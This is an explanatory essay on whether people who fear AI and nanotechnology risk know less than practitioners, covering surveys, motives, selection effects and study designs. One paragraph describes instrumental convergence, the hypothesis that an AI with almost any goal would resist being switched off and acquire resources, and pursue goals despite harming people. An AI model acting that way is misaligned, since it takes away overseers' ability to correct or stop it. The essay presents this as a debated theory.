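# Are the people most worried about AI and nanotechnology less informed than those who work on them?

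## The claim, the reply and what each one means

Artificial intelligence (AI) and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, have both drawn warnings of very large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Many of the best-known warnings came from people outside the two fields, including physicists, philosophers and business executives. Practitioners, meaning people who do AI or nanotechnology research or engineering at a university, company or government body, have often replied that these outsiders do not understand the technology. The usual retort is that practitioners' careers, money and reputations depend on others believing the technology is safe.

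### How each side puts it

On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk called AI the biggest risk facing civilisation and asked governments to regulate it. Two days later Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist and a founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, stated the claim plainly. He told an audience at MIT that people who give such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He added that people who work in the field know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. Axios reported his remarks in *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*.

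Brooks widened the claim a year later, in EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The host, Russ Roberts, asked him about Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the danger a public topic. Brooks answered that none of them had ever done any work in AI, and he said the same of the physicist Max Tegmark and the astronomer Martin Rees. When Roberts asked why that mattered, Brooks said, "They are missing how hard it is." When a person writes a good caption for a photograph of people playing frisbee, he argued, we rightly assume that the person also knows roughly how big a frisbee is and that nobody eats one. We wrongly assume the same of a machine that writes that caption. On his account, outsiders who see a machine perform well credit it with competence it lacks.

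Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) had already made the same argument about Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered with a list of eminent AI researchers who had raised the alarm themselves. In the comments under Brooks's interview, a listener, Robert Wiblin, gave a similar list that included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the researchers behind a 2016 paper on AI safety problems. So as a statement about everyone who worries, Brooks's remark was false when he made it, and it is further from the truth now. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering that leading AI researchers routinely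 debate the odds of extinction. It may still be true that worried people know less on average, even if some of them know a great deal.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the deep-learning methods behind current AI, has given an insider's account that supports the reply about self-interest. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay on his own change of mind published on 12 August 2023, he wrote that researchers who accept that AI might be catastrophic must question the value of their own work. Since most people want to think of themselves as doing good, he argued, human nature inclines them towards "finding comfort in reassuring arguments". He said he had done this himself when he read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of AI, understood the argument, and continued his research, "somehow looking the other way".

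Bengio was writing about career and self-respect, and hardly at all about pay. Other versions of the reply name other motives. GZERO Media reports Bengio's concern that commercial incentives lead executives such as Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, to play down the risk. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, suspected "tribalism", an instinct among researchers to defend one another when they think someone is attacking their field. All of these motives are stakes, if a stake is anything a person gains or loses depending on what people believe about a risk, whether pay, shares, grants, status or loyalty to colleagues. Another unflattering explanation is a habit of mind, which could persist in someone with nothing to lose. Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, traced his fellow AI researchers' lack of concern to the field's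 history, in which several rounds of hype had come to nothing and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded.

### The poll of 2016

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter by asking practitioners. In March 2016 the AAAI, the field's main scholarly society, sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to AI. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, followed by the question "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never.

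Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He added the last two groups together and, according to BioEdge, reported that 92 percent of the fellows put superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni was counting one of the most prominent worriers in the field as evidence that the field was not worried. Bostrom, too, thought that surveys of experts gave late dates too little weight. Unlike Etzioni, though, he had asked AI researchers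 how they expected things to turn out, and more than half of those who answered saw a substantial chance of a bad outcome. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's figures would equally have supported a headline saying that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised only for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended his article as contributing data and said that time would tell on the rest. He did not address the objection that the data concerned a different question.

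The objection is sound, and a line of arithmetic makes it plain. A person's estimate of the danger is the product of two numbers:

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence arrives) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives)

Etzioni's question was only about the first number, the chance that superintelligence arrives, and mostly about when. A fellow who in 2016 gave superintelligence an 80 percent chance of arriving, most likely around 2060, and a 10 percent chance of causing disaster if it did, would have put the overall chance of disaster at 8 percent. A colleague who made the same forecast for its arrival but put the risk of disaster after that at one in a thousand would have ticked the same box. Only the quarter who answered "never" gave a reply that bears directly on safety, because superintelligence can't cause harm if it never arrives.

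Russell argued that even a distant danger can call for work now, and gave the example of an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068, because nobody could say how long a defence would take to build. When to start depends on the time the solution needs as well as the time remaining. Some of the worried have reasoned this way. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but argued that safety would take several decades and that research should therefore begin early. A better argument for waiting than distance alone, and one Bengio recalls having accepted, is that if human-level AI is far off it will probably work quite differently from present systems, and it is hard to design safeguards for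 a machine nobody can describe. That argument concerns when safety research becomes useful, so a person can accept it and still think the eventual danger very large.

### Taking the claim and the reply apart

Both the claim and the reply run together three statements that need separate evidence.

| | The claim, about worried people | The reply, about practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| A difference | They know less than practitioners do | They have a stake in the technology |
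| A cause | They worry because they know less | The stake changes their judgement of the risk |
| A discount | Their worry should therefore count for less | Their reassurance should therefore count for less |

Hawking knew far less about AI engineering than Brooks, but that may not be why he worried. If it was, learning more should have calmed him, and learning more does not calm everyone. Bengio began his research career in 1986 and was untroubled for most of it, until new evidence about the systems he studied changed his mind. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, at 90 percent confidence, and then began to read more of the research on AI safety. His worry grew as he learned more. One man's history cannot show how knowledge affects most people, and a sceptic may think the excitement of 2023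 swayed him. But it does show that the gap in knowledge between Hawking and Brooks is not enough to explain why Hawking worried.

If someone's worry did come from ignorance, whether others should discount it depends on what that person has offered them. If it is an argument, they can check it, and its origin doesn't matter. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page that accompanies a book calling for a halt to work on superintelligence, makes a similar point about motives, saying that the schemes of company executives have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But much of the dispute consists of testimony. People cite a famous name or a percentage, and a listener who cannot check the reasoning has to ask how much the speaker knows and what the speaker stands to gain. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of researchers also points out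 that if nobody working in AI worried about extinction, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured.

The same questions apply to the reply. Brooks has a financial stake in robotics. His MIT CSAIL biography, *Rodney Brooks*, lists three robotics companies that he founded or co-founded. But it is not obvious how this stake affects his views. In the EconTalk interview he also argued that driverless cars would arrive much later, and in a much more limited form, than the industry had promised, which is a surprising argument from someone with an interest in selling robots. A financial interest in a field can tempt people to exaggerate what its technology can do as well as to minimise its dangers. These temptations conflict, because a machine that can do very little is neither a good investment nor a threat. Even if a stake has biased a practitioner's judgement, the right discount may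 be small, and the judgement is still informative to anyone who knows the direction and size of the bias.

Worried people have stakes as well. One of the AAAI fellows in Etzioni's article called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" whose institute's job was to find threats to humanity. Critics of the AI companies suspect their leaders of talking up the danger to gain status and attract investment. Anyone who discounts reassurance because of who pays for it should apply the same rule to warnings, and it is not clear in advance which side would lose more credibility.

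### Two kinds of knowledge

The claim "they know less" is also incomplete unless it specifies what they know less about. Building knowledge is knowledge of how to make a technology work, which people gain through hands-on research or engineering. Risk knowledge is knowledge of how the technology could do harm. When Brooks says that outsiders miss how hard it is, he is talking about building knowledge, and he is probably right about many of them. In the arithmetic above, building knowledge bears mostly on whether and when a powerful system will arrive, and bears less on what the system would do afterwards.

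AI safety researchers, for example, use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that a machine with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help it to reach the goal. A person can train excellent image classifiers for years without meeting this idea. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with safety concepts of this sort, while the most concerned were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

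However, familiarity with a term from the safety literature measures who has read that literature, and people who think it mistaken have little reason to read it. The two sides disagree partly about whether instrumental convergence counts as knowledge of a risk or only as a theory popular among people who already worry. Brooks has argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that the program could understand this and carry on, since nobody had put those people's interests into its goal, and forty years of building robots does not settle which of them is right.

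The two kinds of knowledge are easier to tell apart in nanotechnology, once two meanings of that word are separated. One meaning is nanomaterials, which are materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre. They are already in use, for example as titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen, silver particles in wound dressings, and carbon nanotubes in plastics and batteries. As with any new chemical, people worry that they may harm the workers who breathe them in, the people who use them, or the rivers they wash into. A chemist who grows carbon nanotubes has building knowledge, such as which catalyst and temperature will produce tubes of a given length. Toxicologists found that long, stiff nanotubes can inflame tissue in mice much as asbestos fibres do, which skill at growing the tubes would not have revealed.

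Molecular manufacturing, by contrast, is a proposal to build objects atom by atom with programmable machines that do not yet exist. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea, and the computer scientist Bill Joy later warned about it. People fear that it could lead to machines that copy themselves without limit and to cheap and terrible new weapons. Knowledge of how to build things is relevant to these fears, because if the chemist Richard Smalley was right that such machines cannot work, the fears are unfounded. But whether the machines can work is a separate question from whether sunscreen is safe, so asking if "nanotechnology experts" are less worried than other people invites an answer that mixes the two.

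### The deficit model

The claim reflects an old theory about the public, the deficit model, in which people fear a technology because they lack knowledge of it, so explaining the science should remove the fear. Etzioni gave a clear example when he compared worries about AI with the weavers' attacks on mechanical looms. In the passage that Russell quotes, Etzioni attributes such reactions to people not knowing what a new technology will do to their livelihoods and sense of self: "when we don't know, our fearful minds fill in the details."

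Sociologists of science have criticised this view for decades. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, note that scientists and policymakers have commonly blamed mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, an explanation that social research has shown to be flawed. One objection is that much of what people fear has little to do with how a device works, so explaining the mechanism doesn't address it. People ask who controls the device, who profits, who will bear the harm, and whether the officials vouching for it have been honest before.

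The other objection is that the experts may be the ones who lack knowledge. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 dropped radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, government scientists told sheep farmers that restrictions on selling their animals would last about three weeks, but they lasted for years. The scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, and the hills were acid peat. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they distrusted the scientists for good reasons, including that the scientists had disregarded what farmers knew about their own land and flocks.

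This criticism is weaker against Brooks than it may seem. Sociologists aimed it at a theory about the general public, but Hawking and Rees were eminent scientists. It also shows only that we can't assume that ignorance causes a fear. Ignorance may still be the cause in a particular case, and to find out, researchers would have to measure what people know, or change it and see what happens to the fear. The same caution applies when worried people apply the deficit model to experts instead of the public. Krueger writes that AI researchers are often ignorant of the arguments for extinction risk, and Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin by teaching AI practitioners its basic concepts. Both expect that practitioners who knew more would worry more, and that claim needs the same kind of evidence.

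## Explanations of the gap and the tests that could tell them apart

The claim about ignorance and the reply about self-interest both assume that practitioners worry less than outsiders. This is not a safe assumption about experts in general. Johansson and Boholm (2017), in *Scientists’ Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, reviewed earlier research on risk perception and thought there was arguably little support for the idea that experts judge risk differently from non-scientists. If practitioners do worry less, there are at least four possible explanations, and people on either side of the dispute usually mention only two of them.

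### Four explanations

Brooks argues that people who build the systems fear them less because they see how often the systems fail. The rival explanation is that people who would lose money, status or friends if others thought the field dangerous come to believe that it is safe, or at least say so.

A stake can have this effect without anyone lying. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the economist Charles Manski's list of ways policy analysts come to express more certainty than their evidence allows. One is to pick assumptions that lead to a conclusion the analyst had already chosen. For example, an engineer who would like AI to be safe can assume that companies will test each system thoroughly before releasing it, while someone raising money for safety research can assume that they won't. Both can then reason carefully and honestly from their assumption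 to the conclusion they prefer.

The third explanation is selection, meaning that the groups differ because of who joins, stays or answers a survey, not because membership changes people. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a reason not to work on it. Temperament could matter too, since optimists about technology may be more likely to become engineers. Johansson and Boholm cite a study in which experts' estimates of future sea-level rise depended partly on whether they leaned towards optimism or pessimism.

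Finally, the groups may have different risks in mind. When asked how much AI worries them, a practitioner may think of biased hiring software, while an outsider may think of machines that escape human control. The range of possible answers is wide. O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most and sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens to people whose knowledge or circumstances change.

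| Explanation | People who learn more without joining | People who join | People who leave | People who change employer but do the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge reassures | Worry falls | Worry falls gradually, as they learn | Little change, because they keep what they learned | No change |
| A stake reassures | No change | Worry falls soon after they gain the stake | Worry rises as they lose the stake | Worry falls if the new stake is larger and rises if it is smaller |
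| Unworried people choose the field | No change | No change, because they worried less beforehand | No change in any one person, but the worried leave more often | No change in any one person, but the worried move to employers they think careful |
| The groups have different risks in mind | General worry changes only if they hear of a new risk | A different risk comes to mind, but worry about each named risk stays the same | The same as for joining, in reverse | No change, unless the new job draws attention to another risk |

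In the table, "knowledge" means knowing how to build the technology, which is what Brooks had in mind. Knowing about its risks might well raise worry. Joining a field is a poor test of his explanation against the reply, because a new engineer gains skills, a salary and colleagues all at once. Leaving the field or changing employer is a better test. A chemist who moves from a nanotube manufacturer to a university still knows how to make nanotubes but no longer depends on selling them.

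More than one explanation can be true. Calm people may enter a field and then grow calmer because of what they learn and the money they earn there. The useful question is then how much of the gap each process accounts for.

### How selection alone can produce a gap

Career choice alone can make practitioners less likely to worry than outsiders, even if both groups know the same amount and nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 people are equally informed about AI and half of them worry about it. If 5 percent of the 500 worried people and 15 percent of the 500 unworried people enter the field, it will have 25 worried practitioners and 75 unworried ones. Of the 900 people who stay outside, 475, or 53 percent, are worried, compared with 25 percent of practitioners.

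The two groups have the same information and differ only in how people sorted themselves into them. The gap is therefore not a sign that AI is safe, nor does it show that money has corrupted anyone. Many readers would still take an accurate newspaper report of the gap as reassurance that AI is safe.

People also sort themselves after they join. Suppose that each year 20 percent of the worried practitioners leave, against 5 percent of the unworried, and that nobody replaces them. After five years, about 8 of the 25 worried practitioners and 58 of the 75 unworried ones remain, so 12 percent are worried. A researcher would then find that 25 percent of newcomers are worried but only 12 percent of people with five years' experience are, as Brooks's explanation predicts, even though nobody has changed their mind.

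Survey results also depend on who replies. Suppose 500 of 2,000 practitioners are worried. If 15 percent of the worried reply and only 5 percent of the rest do, the survey will collect 75 replies from each group and put the share of worried practitioners at 50 percent, when the true figure is 25 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers and analysed 4,260 responses. They assume that their survey has some bias of this kind but do not say in which direction.

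All of these figures are invented, and real figures could show the opposite pattern in some jobs. Many people become AI safety researchers because they already worry about AI, so their high level of worry is no better evidence of danger than other practitioners' low level of worry is evidence of safety. To interpret either, we need to know what people thought before they chose the work.

### How much an expert's word is worth

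A listener who cannot check an expert's reasoning still has to decide how far to change their mind when the expert says a technology is safe. They can work this out with probability theory if they can estimate how often the expert would say "safe" if the technology were safe, and how often if it were dangerous.

Start from even odds. A disinterested expert, meaning one with no stake, says "safe" 90 percent of the time if the technology is safe and 30 percent of the time if it is dangerous. The rest of the time this expert gives a warning. When the listener hears "safe", the probability that the technology is safe becomes

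P(safe, given "safe") = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75 percent

An expert with a stake in the technology is more willing to reassure, and says "safe" 98 percent of the time if it is safe and 70 percent of the time if it is dangerous. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.70), or 58 percent, that the technology is safe. This reassurance is still evidence, but it raises the listener's confidence by only 8 points, compared with 25 for the disinterested expert's.

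The order reverses for warnings. The disinterested expert warns 70 percent of the time if there is danger and 10 percent of the time if there is none, so a warning raises the probability of danger to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10), about 88 percent. The expert with a stake warns 30 percent of the time if there is danger and 2 percent of the time if there is none, so a warning from this expert raises the probability to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), about 94 percent.

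| Expert | Says "safe" when it is safe | Says "safe" when it is dangerous | Probability of safety after "safe" | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90% | 30% | 75% | 88% |
| With a stake | 98% | 70% | 58% | 94% |

A warning against the speaker's own interest deserves more weight than a disinterested one only if the stake suppresses false alarms by a larger proportion than it does true ones, though people often treat the extra weight as obvious. In the example, the stake cut true alarms from 70 to 30 percent, a little more than half, and false alarms from 10 to 2 percent, or four-fifths. If it had halved both, to 35 and 5 percent, a warning would have been worth exactly as much as the disinterested expert's. If it had cut true alarms to 14 percent and false alarms only to 5 percent, a warning would have raised the probability of danger to just 74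 percent.

That last case could plausibly hold at some companies. Staff who have seen real evidence of danger may be the ones managers watch most closely and may own the most valuable shares, while a disgruntled employee with only a suspicion may have little left to lose. When someone resigns to warn the public, the sacrifice makes it more likely that they are sincere. Whether the warning is also more likely to be correct depends on who else would have resigned and for what reasons.

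The expert with a stake is the less reliable source overall, even though a warning from that expert is stronger evidence of danger. If cases were split evenly between safe and dangerous technologies, the disinterested expert would be right 80 percent of the time and the expert with a stake 64 percent. The expert with a stake would also rarely warn, giving reassurance in 84 percent of cases.

Numbers could make up for bias if experts with a stake reached their opinions independently. It would then take four of them saying "safe" to provide stronger evidence than one disinterested expert saying the same. But practitioners who share an employer, a source of funding or a loyalty to colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, so the hundredth reassurance from such a group may add almost nothing to the first.

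The same arithmetic applies to people who profit from alarm. If a researcher's grants depend on the danger being real, and the researcher warns 98 percent of the time when there is danger and 70 percent of the time when there is none, a warning raises the probability of danger only from 50 to 58 percent. If the same researcher says there is no danger, the listener should be 94 percent sure there is none.

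### The certainty trough

Brooks's explanation implies that people are more confident in a technology the closer they are to it. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, considered the same idea in *The Certainty Trough* (1998), along with the idea that people ignorant of a technology would be fearful of it, and called this an oversimplification. He proposed a curve with a dip in the middle, which plots how uncertain people are about a technology against their distance from the place where knowledge about it is produced.

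Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the knowledge. They remember the failed tests and the judgements they had to make when the data were unclear. Uncertainty is low one step away from this work, among committed users such as managers, officials and others who rely on the technology or belong to the organisation behind it. They receive the results as finished numbers. Uncertainty is high again among the alienated, who distrust that organisation or favour a rival technology. *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* starts from a similar idea about producers, that people who know more about a discipline should also be able to see more of what it has yet to find out.

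MacKenzie drew the curve mainly from the history of nuclear missiles. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers made missile guidance more precise, he conducted 140 interviews with guidance and navigation technologists, military officers and defence officials, including the former US defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger. Engineers had to infer how close to its target a missile would land in a war, because the United States had not tested its long-range missiles on the Arctic routes they would have to fly. They knew how many assumptions went into their estimates. Officials who planned around the missiles tended to trust the accuracy figures, while critics of the missile programmes doubted them altogether.

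The evidence is suggestive rather than strong. MacKenzie presented the curve as a schematic pattern suggested by several pieces of research, not as a plot of anyone's measured certainty. His interviews also had limits, which he described when he was interviewed for Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018), *STS and its Challenging Obligations*. People who worked on nuclear weapons took care not to reveal secrets, because the criminal penalties were harsh, so some may have had more doubts than they could tell him. MacKenzie was not a neutral observer, since he belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, although another scholar criticised the book for failing to condemn the enterprise.

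*Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) examined the computer models that guided the British government's response to foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock infection, in 2001. David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary inquiry that the modelling projected "what the outcome would be" under various control measures. An article in a scientific journal described the same model as something that could help people explore the expected effects of those measures. King was a chemist who used the modellers' results, and MacKenzie would expect people in roughly that position to be the most certain. But one official's remark is weak evidence for a general rule, and King had a policy to defend.

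Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) challenged the assumption that producers judge their own work best. She observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found that the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see their models' flaws. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, because people in many places build parts of a climate model. The same is true of a large AI system. An engineer who writes its training software may know little about the data, and has to take a colleague's word for what the safety tests found.

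O'Donovan and colleagues, citing MacKenzie, predicted that AI researchers would be more uncertain than people one step removed from the research, and concluded that their survey supported this. Their results show that researchers have many different worries, but this does not establish that they are uncertain, because each could be quite sure of their own opinion. The survey also had no separate sample of the investors, executives and officials who would be one step removed.

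If the curve is roughly right, the size of the gap between insiders and outsiders will depend on which insiders a survey reaches. Chief executives and investors often speak for AI in public, and many count as committed users in MacKenzie's scheme. Adding them to a sample of researchers would make "insiders" look more certain than the people who do the research.

The curve is about confidence, though, and confidence that a technology works is different from confidence that it is harmless. Critics of the missile programmes doubted that the missiles would land where officials said, whereas many people who fear advanced AI or molecular manufacturing fear that it will work extremely well. An engineer who doubts that a system will ever become powerful has a reason to worry less, but one who doubts that anyone can control it has a reason to worry more. Survey researchers would have to ask about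 both kinds of doubt before using the curve to predict worry.

### Studies that would separate the explanations

A single survey can measure the gap but cannot explain it, because all four explanations predict that practitioners will appear less worried. Experiments that randomly assign a stake remove selection, but the stake is usually small and lasts about an hour, while a career lasts decades. Studies of people's working lives are therefore also needed, even though they are slower and less controlled.

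The most direct approach is to survey people before and after they join the AI industry, for example by questioning doctoral students before they choose jobs and again three years later. If, for example, 25 percent of those who later join were worried at the start, against 53 percent of those who go elsewhere, and the figures three years later are 15 and 48 percent, the final gap is 33 points. Selection accounts for 28 of these, because they were there before anyone joined. Worry fell by 5 points among those who went elsewhere, perhaps because of something in the news, and by 10 among those who joined. If the news would have affected both groups equally, the effect of joining is the remaining 5 points.

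Those 5 points could come from what people have learned about the field or from earning a living in it, and the people themselves may be unable to tell which. MacKenzie, who went on to study financial markets, said that he now saw virtues in markets that he had not seen 30 or 40 years before. His view could have changed because he had learned a great deal about finance by then, or because he had spent years working out how the people he studied thought and believed it would be wrong to accept their hospitality and then denounce them.

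People who leave their jobs can help separate the effects of knowledge and stake, because they keep their knowledge and lose at least part of their stake. But some leave because they have become worried, so departures that people did not choose are much more useful. If a company closes a laboratory for financial reasons, researchers could compare its staff's views before and after with those of staff at a laboratory that stayed open. They would also need to record where people went, because a former employee may keep shares in the company or acquire a new stake by joining a rival or a campaign group.

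Another approach is to compare people with equal expertise but unequal stakes. Johansson and Boholm describe a study by Barke and Jenkins-Smith, which found that university scientists tended to rate the risks of nuclear energy and nuclear waste higher than experts who worked more directly with the industry. They also cite a tobacco study in which experts' understanding of the risks of smoking varied with the kind of organisation that employed them. To apply this method to AI, researchers would pair university and company staff with the same speciality, years of experience and publication record. Comparing people who develop nanomaterials with people who study their toxicity would not work, because the two groups differ in training as well as in stake.

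Matching makes Brooks's explanation less plausible as the cause of any remaining difference, but it does not rule out selection, because a nuclear physicist who distrusts reactors may prefer a university job. Experts may also differ in what they see as their duty. Johansson and Boholm mention research on whether experts think they should warn people of possible hazards or reassure them that they need not worry too much. Two people with the same knowledge and salary could give different answers about risk just because they disagree about that duty.

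A sudden change in stake avoids much of this problem, because people's knowledge and temperament hardly change in a week. Some private companies let staff sell shares on set dates. Suppose one of them allows this only after two years' service. Staff with 23 and 25 months' service joined at about the same time and know about as much. If the two groups were equally worried before the sale and the eligible group became more worried afterwards, the change in their stake would be the most likely cause. Researchers should compare everyone who was allowed to sell, including those who didn't, with everyone who wasn't, because worried people may be the keenest to sell. A null result would not rule out an effect from other stakes, since staff who have sold their shares still have salaries, reputations and friends in the field. The effect could also be small because, as with Brooks's robotics companies,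 shareholders gain from belief in the technology's power as well as in its safety.

None of these designs shows whether a stake changes what people believe or only what they say. To find out, researchers can randomly assign practitioners to answer anonymously or under their own names. If the anonymous group reports more worry, some practitioners are understating their worry when named. If the two groups give the same answers, either the stake has no effect or it has changed what people sincerely believe, and researchers would need the other designs to tell which.

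Experts can say very different things to different audiences. Christley and colleagues quote a scientific paper on the 2001 epidemic which claimed that a model could in many cases predict exactly which farms the disease would reach. The following year, one of its authors helped write a report that judged predictions for single farms too uncertain to be of much use. Christley and colleagues point out that the paper was making the case for a new method, while the report was a government department's internal review of how it used models.

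A survey can use a coin toss to protect people who don't trust a promise of anonymity. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers "yes, I am worried" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether that person is worried, but the survey can still estimate how many people in the group are. If 60 percent say yes, about 50 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who told the truth, so about 20 percent of the group are worried. At that level of worry, the survey needs six times as many respondents to be as precise as one that asks directly.

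Scored forecasts address the separate question of who is right. Researchers ask practitioners and outsiders for the probability of events whose outcomes will soon be known. They score each answer by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a practitioner gives each of ten possible accidents a 5 percent chance and an outsider gives each a 30 percent chance. If one accident happens, the practitioner's average score is 0.09 and the outsider's is 0.13. If two happen, the scores are 0.18 and 0.17, and the outsider is slightly ahead. Because a single event can change who scores better, this test needs a great many forecasts. It also cannot score the forecast that matters most to the worried, because if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be alive to score it.

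Finally, researchers can measure knowledge directly instead of inferring it from job titles. They would need separate tests for knowledge of how to build the technology and knowledge of its risks. If Brooks is right, people who score high on the first test should worry less, whether or not they work in the field. If practitioners are calm but outsiders with the same scores are not, something other than knowing how to build the technology must explain the difference.

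The test of risk knowledge is harder to write for AI, because people disagree about which theories count as knowledge. Questions about what a particular experiment found would be fairer than questions about whether a theory is true, and sceptics and worried researchers could each write half of them. Those running the study should also test whether the groups have different risks in mind. They could ask a random half of each group how worried they are about AI in general, and the other half how worried they are about one named harm happening by a given date. If the gap between practitioners and outsiders appears only on the general question, the two groups probably had different risks in mind when they answered it.

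### How many people such a study needs

Small samples can hide a real difference or suggest a false one. Suppose that 15 percent of one group and 25 percent of another are worried. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference that does not exist, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

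n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.15)²

n = 7.84 × 0.315 / 0.01 ≈ 247

So the study needs about 250 people in each group. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more people, about 900 in each group to distinguish 15 percent from 20 percent. Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows had 80 replies. With two groups of that size, if one group's figure were 15 percent, the other's would have to be about 34 percent or more for a researcher to reliably detect the difference.

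Finding 250 suitable people is often the hard part. If people responded at the rate O'Donovan and colleagues achieved, a researcher would have to invite nearly 6,000 to fill each group. If 5 percent of staff leave a company each year, a study of 250 leavers has to start with 5,000 employees, which is more than many AI companies have. Few companies would have 250 people within a month or two of the date when they are allowed to sell their shares.

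Following the same people over time requires fewer people than comparing separate groups, because each person serves as their own comparison. If worry falls from 25 to 15 percent because 12 percent of people stop worrying and 2 percent start, about 110 people are enough to detect the change. Researchers would still need a second group who did not change jobs, to check whether worry was falling everywhere that year.

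## Surveys comparing AI researchers with the public

Several teams have compared AI researchers' views on AI with the public's. The researchers were more hopeful every time, but the two groups often gave similar answers about particular risks. That similarity is unexpected under both Brooks's claim and the reply about self-interest.

### Pew's experts and the American public

The best-known comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The adults belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits from randomly drawn home addresses. Pew gave some adults' answers more weight than others so that the sample matched the country in sex, race, education, party and other respects.

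Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because weighting requires a reliable picture of the whole group and nobody has one for people who work on AI. It warned that the results represent only the experts who replied. To find them, its researchers listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, and emailed those who lived in the United States. Some of the conferences were about business, policy, social science or ethics, and anyone whose work or research related to AI could take part. The sample therefore includes both people who build AI and people who study its effects on society, including its risks.

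| Pew's question | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI will be good for the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
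| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |

Part of this pattern fits Brooks's view. An engineer who sees AI systems fail every day has reason to doubt that they will soon replace most workers, and equally good reason to worry about false information, since false answers are among those failures. But 62 percent of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33 percent of the public, so the experts did not simply have a lower opinion of AI's abilities.

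The pattern is also consistent with neither group being ignorant or biased. Three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, while 43 percent of the public expected it to harm them. Both groups may have been right about their own prospects. Someone who expects to gain from a technology and someone who expects to lose from it can agree on all the facts and still differ over whether they are more excited or more concerned.

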